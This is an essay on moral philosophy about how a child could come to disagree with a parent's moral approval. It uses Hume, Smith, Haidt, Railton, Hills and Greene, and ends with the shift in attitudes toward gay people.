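Hume described the correction in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, part of his *Treatise*. He thought moral approval came from sympathy, and people sympathise more with those close to them than with strangers. Yet they approve equally of the same good qualities "in China as in England". He argued that they learn to allow for distance, just as they don't think a beautiful face has become plainer when they see it from twenty paces away. A hard-working servant may inspire more affection than reading about Marcus Brutus does, but we don't therefore call the servant the more admirable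 man.

To make this correction, we judge people by their effect on those who deal with them, ignoring whether those affected are our friends and whether we ourselves gain or lose. Hume thought we need this shared standpoint because we couldn't talk sensibly to each other if everybody judged only from their own position. He admitted that sometimes our feelings don't change and we correct only our language.

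So the girl can ask how her behaviour looks to the people who rely on her, including Marek. From their point of view, her father seems to have said "fine" because of his distance from the situation, and she has found him wrong using only sympathy. Adam Smith added a motive for doing this. He thought people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, even if they are "praised by nobody" (quoted in Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith and Loveliness*). They therefore try to see their own conduct as a "fair and impartial spectator" would (*The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Econlib). If the girl wants to deserve her father's praise, she has a reason to worry when he gives it too easily.

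A philosophy class gives a small example of this kind of correction. In *Moral Learning*, Peter Railton (2017) describes asking his students whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall, killing its rider, to save five pedestrians. Only 38% said yes. Two-thirds had been picturing the scene from inside the car. Once they had seen that result, 57% said yes, and a week later 63% did. There were fewer than forty students, and Railton doesn't present the polls as a controlled experiment. Some students may also have guessed which answer their professor wanted, which would make this an example of learning from approval.

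A more serious limit of Hume's correction is that it removes the bias that comes from a person's own position, but not a bias that everyone shares. If the whole town believes that foreigners don't mind being let down, the girl can imagine herself in Marek's place and still imagine not minding. The townspeople's need to talk to one another doesn't help much either, since they can get on well without talking to Marek.

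### Do the reasons come afterwards?

Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, which *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* lists among the leading theories of the 2000s, resembles Hume's view. Haidt holds that quick feelings produce most moral judgements and that reasons mostly come afterwards, when people want to defend a judgement or persuade someone.

His best-known evidence is a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, using plenty of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. People condemn them, struggle to say why, and still condemn them, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. If judgement normally works this way, a father's reasons may be a bad guide to his verdicts. He may have thought of "She was counting on that book" after getting annoyed, and his daughter would then be learning how he defends his verdicts rather than how he reaches them.

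Railton doubts that the dumbfounded people lack a reason. He tells a matching story in which Janet and Matt, also brother and sister, play Russian roulette on holiday. Nobody gets hurt, and they feel closer for it. Anyone can explain that this was wrong because they took a terrible risk for fun. Julie and Mark also risked serious harm to themselves and their relationship, so people who condemn them may be responding to that risk, even if they can't put it into words. The parallel shows that people had a reason to condemn Julie and Mark, but not that this reason led them to do so.

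Even if Haidt is right about most judgements, a thought that comes too late to influence one judgement could still influence the next. A few such cases would be enough for the girl to begin disagreeing with her father.

### Reasons as pointers

Particularists like Dancy don't expect either verdicts or reasons to teach moral principles. John McDowell thinks a kind person has a trained sensitivity to what each situation requires, and that no set of rules could capture all of it. Burnyeat finds a similar idea in Aristotle, who thought people could learn a general attitude from scattered cases, and that this attitude doesn't reduce to rules.

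On this view, "she was counting on that book" directs the girl's attention rather than giving her a rule about books or about counting on people. This fits Wu's psychological account in *Attunement and Reason*, on which people can act on a reason only if they attend to it, and being attuned to a reason means being ready to attend to it. After a few remarks like her father's, the girl may notice by herself that Marek has been glancing at the gate all afternoon. This explains fairly well how one sentence can improve her judgement of situations it doesn't mention.

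It explains less well how she could show that her father is wrong. She can tell him to look at Marek's face, but he may look and shrug. She has no principle to hold him to, and he taught her what to look for. A particularist may say that moral arguments often end with one person asking another to look again. That's true, but we still need to know how the girl came to see something her father doesn't.

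### Taking a reason on trust

Hills begins with a puzzle. If you wonder whether to eat meat, you can reasonably take a friend's word for it that animals suffer, but it seems odd to take her word for it that eating them is wrong. Hills thinks you might gain knowledge that way but would still lack understanding, which is a set of abilities. To understand why it was wrong to stay at home on the rainy Friday, the girl must be able to:

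- follow her father's explanation that her friend was counting on the book
- give that explanation in her own words
- conclude, from the fact that her friend was counting on the book, that staying at home was wrong
- supply that reason when she has heard only the verdict
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a promised telephone call
- give the right reason in that similar case.

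Feedback with reasons doesn't guarantee any of this. The girl can take her father's word for why it was wrong, just as she can take his word that it was wrong. If somebody asks her why, she can correctly answer, "Because my friend was counting on it," yet she may have no idea what to think about the telephone call. Hills compares understanding to knowing how to swim, which people rarely learn from a description. In a later paper, *Moral testimony* (2019), Hills distinguishes teaching that passes on second-hand knowledge from teaching that produces first-hand knowledge.

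Trusting somebody else's verdict can still be best. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but recognises only the blatant kind. When women he knows call a man sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them. Peter judges better by deferring to them than he would by relying on his own reasoning. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* also objects that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it leaves out first-hand experience. A girl whose friends have let her down may understand something about promises that she couldn't have learned from any explanation.

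The list has a different weakness when it comes to dissent, because a learner could have all six abilities and apply them to a falsehood. The girl could follow the explanation "he's only a foreigner", put it in her own words, and extend it to a French dentist without help. Hills wouldn't call this understanding, because you can't understand why something is true if it's false. But the girl couldn't tell the difference by examining her own abilities. Having them means she can reason without her father's help, but it doesn't mean she can reject what he taught her.

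### Learning more than the teacher rewards

Railton argues that unspoken learning can give the girl more than a store of her father's approvals. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain replays routes through the maze and begins to construct short cuts that the rat has never taken. A learner with a map isn't limited to the paths that earned a reward. Railton thinks that children make a similar map of people, covering what people want, what hurts them and whom to trust, and that moral intuitions draw on it.

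He counts learning as moral if it leads to judgements that are impartial, general, consistent and independent of authority, that guide what the learner thinks and does, and that treat harm and benefit to others as mattering in themselves. None of these requires the learner to state a reason. In one of his classroom cases, you could beckon to a man so that he steps in front of a runaway trolley and stops it with his body. In another, you could wave five workers off the track, knowing that a sixth will misread the wave and step into the trolley's path. The gestures are nearly the same, but 58% of his students said not to beckon and 87% said to wave. As with the trapdoor and the side track, the movement alone can't explain the difference in their answers.

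Railton's evidence about children is more directly about dissent. Preschoolers resist hurting someone even when an adult in charge makes a new rule requiring it. From about the age of six, some children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat, and they mention animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do. They may have got the idea from a friend or a picture book, but they can't have learned it from their parents approving of vegetarian meals.

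Joshua Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, accepts most of this account but is less optimistic about where it leads. He argues that good intuitions require representative cases and a trainer whose feedback reflects the right values. Learning to fish in the Caribbean is poor preparation for ice fishing in Manitoba. However cleverly a rat learns, it will learn to eat its favourite food even if that food contains a slow poison it can't taste. Greene expects these problems to be worst in disputes between groups, because each group trains its own members.

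Railton concedes much of this. Children see only a small part of their society, and those from groups that others look down on often absorb the same stereotypes about themselves. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* adds that even if a sophisticated process produced our intuitions, philosophers who rely on them still need to give a reason for trusting them. I think Greene is right that better learning can't make up for bad teaching by itself, because a learner can't correct her father if she has only him to learn from.

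### Where could disagreement come from?

Most children have several teachers. If the girl's grandmother says "bad" about Marek's book, at least one of the two adults is wrong if there is a single right answer, but the girl may decide that there isn't one. May reports that Nichols argues that people take disagreement as a sign that a claim is true only relative to something. For example, a child in Australia learns that July is a winter month, hears people in films call it summer, and works out that it depends on where you live. The girl might similarly conclude that promises to foreigners count at her grandmother's house but not at home.

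To get any further, she has to ask which adult is more likely to be right. Children do this with facts, and Railton cites evidence that as they get older they become more willing to believe a reliable stranger over a less reliable carer. Moral judgements are harder to check than facts such as whether an adult has named a cup correctly. But she could also take into account the verdict of Marek, who is angry with her. Setman, in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, argues that blame is one of the main ways people become attuned to reasons over time. Blame can come from the person she has wronged as well as from her teachers.

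She may also notice that her father is inconsistent. When a foreign customer broke a promise to *him*, he complained for a week. He must change something to be consistent, but he could start keeping his word to foreigners, stop expecting them to keep theirs, or insist that business is different. To choose among these, the girl needs some idea of which differences matter, and her father has been teaching her that nationality does.

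An act's consequences can contradict the approval it received. The girl's father says "fine", but she sees Marek still waiting at the window at six o'clock. This will count against her father's approval only if she already minds when somebody is miserable, as Hume and Railton both think children normally do. She also has to see Marek waiting; if she avoids his street, she can go on believing that nobody minded.

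Someone who sees what matters morally and cares about it may still not conclude that their teachers are wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing, as he has always heard, that this is stealing and that he will go to hell for it. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* discusses Huck as someone who appreciates moral reasons implicitly. According to the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, he deserves credit if he helps Jim because he cares about what actually makes the act right, whether or not he thinks of it as a moral consideration. That seems fair to Huck, but his dissent is only partial, because he acts against his teachers while still believing that they are right.

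To believe that they are wrong, he would have needed to apply ordinary reasoning to what they had taught him. The girl may learn such reasoning in a science lesson, where her teacher asks whether a sample was fair or whether there might be another explanation. She can ask the same questions at home. If she had grown up in Marek's family, she presumably wouldn't believe that promises to foreigners don't count. This doesn't prove the belief false, but it gives her a reason to look for support for it beyond her father's word. *Experiments In Vivo, In Vitro, and In Cathedra* (2014) makes the related point that because reasoning always depends on how things happen to be, any reasoner can come to question even her most basic assumptions about what she ought to do.

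Approval can help with this. If her father praises good questions, he strengthens an ability that she can use to challenge him. At first she may argue with him only because he enjoys it. We can tell whether she has learned more than that by seeing if she keeps asking about Marek after her father stops smiling.

### Changing one's mind about gay people

For centuries, people in many societies learned from their families and religion to disapprove of homosexuality. In the United States and elsewhere, attitudes changed dramatically within a few decades. Some psychologists thought the hostility came from an automatic disgust rooted in natural selection, but if so, it should have been very hard to change.

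May argues that, at least in the United States, parents teaching their children a kinder rule can explain only a small part of the change in attitudes towards gay people. Attitudes changed across many age groups, ethnic groups and religious denominations, so a great many adults must have revised what they already believed. They also don't seem to have simply obeyed an authority who told them that "love thy neighbour" applied to gay people too.

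Railton's explanation is that people got better evidence. As more gay people lived openly, often suffering greatly for it, others discovered that they already worked, worshipped and ate dinner with gay people. They already had some of the evidence but hadn't known it was about gay people. A mother might have known for twenty years that her daughter was kind before learning that she was gay.

May puts more weight on consistency. The mother could not consistently respect her daughter's relationship and condemn other same-sex relationships. She could have resolved the conflict by rejecting her daughter, as some parents did, but May thinks that many people instead came to accept gay people in general. The explanations fit together. To be consistent, the mother had to choose between her daughter and the rule, and experience had made her daughter much harder to give up because she was surer of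 her than of the rule.

A change of opinion isn't always an improvement, since whole populations have also learned to hate their neighbours. But there is good reason to call this change learning, because people were taking account of facts about gay people's lives that they had to ignore to hold the old view. Hume would have recognised the change as a correction for distance.

Approval must have changed some people's minds too. May points out that people follow the opinions of those they trust, so once enough friends, ministers and politicians had changed their views, others could follow them. But this can't explain why the first people changed theirs. If a mother stood by her daughter while her family, church and neighbours all disapproved, she couldn't have learned to do so from anyone's approval, except perhaps her daughter's.
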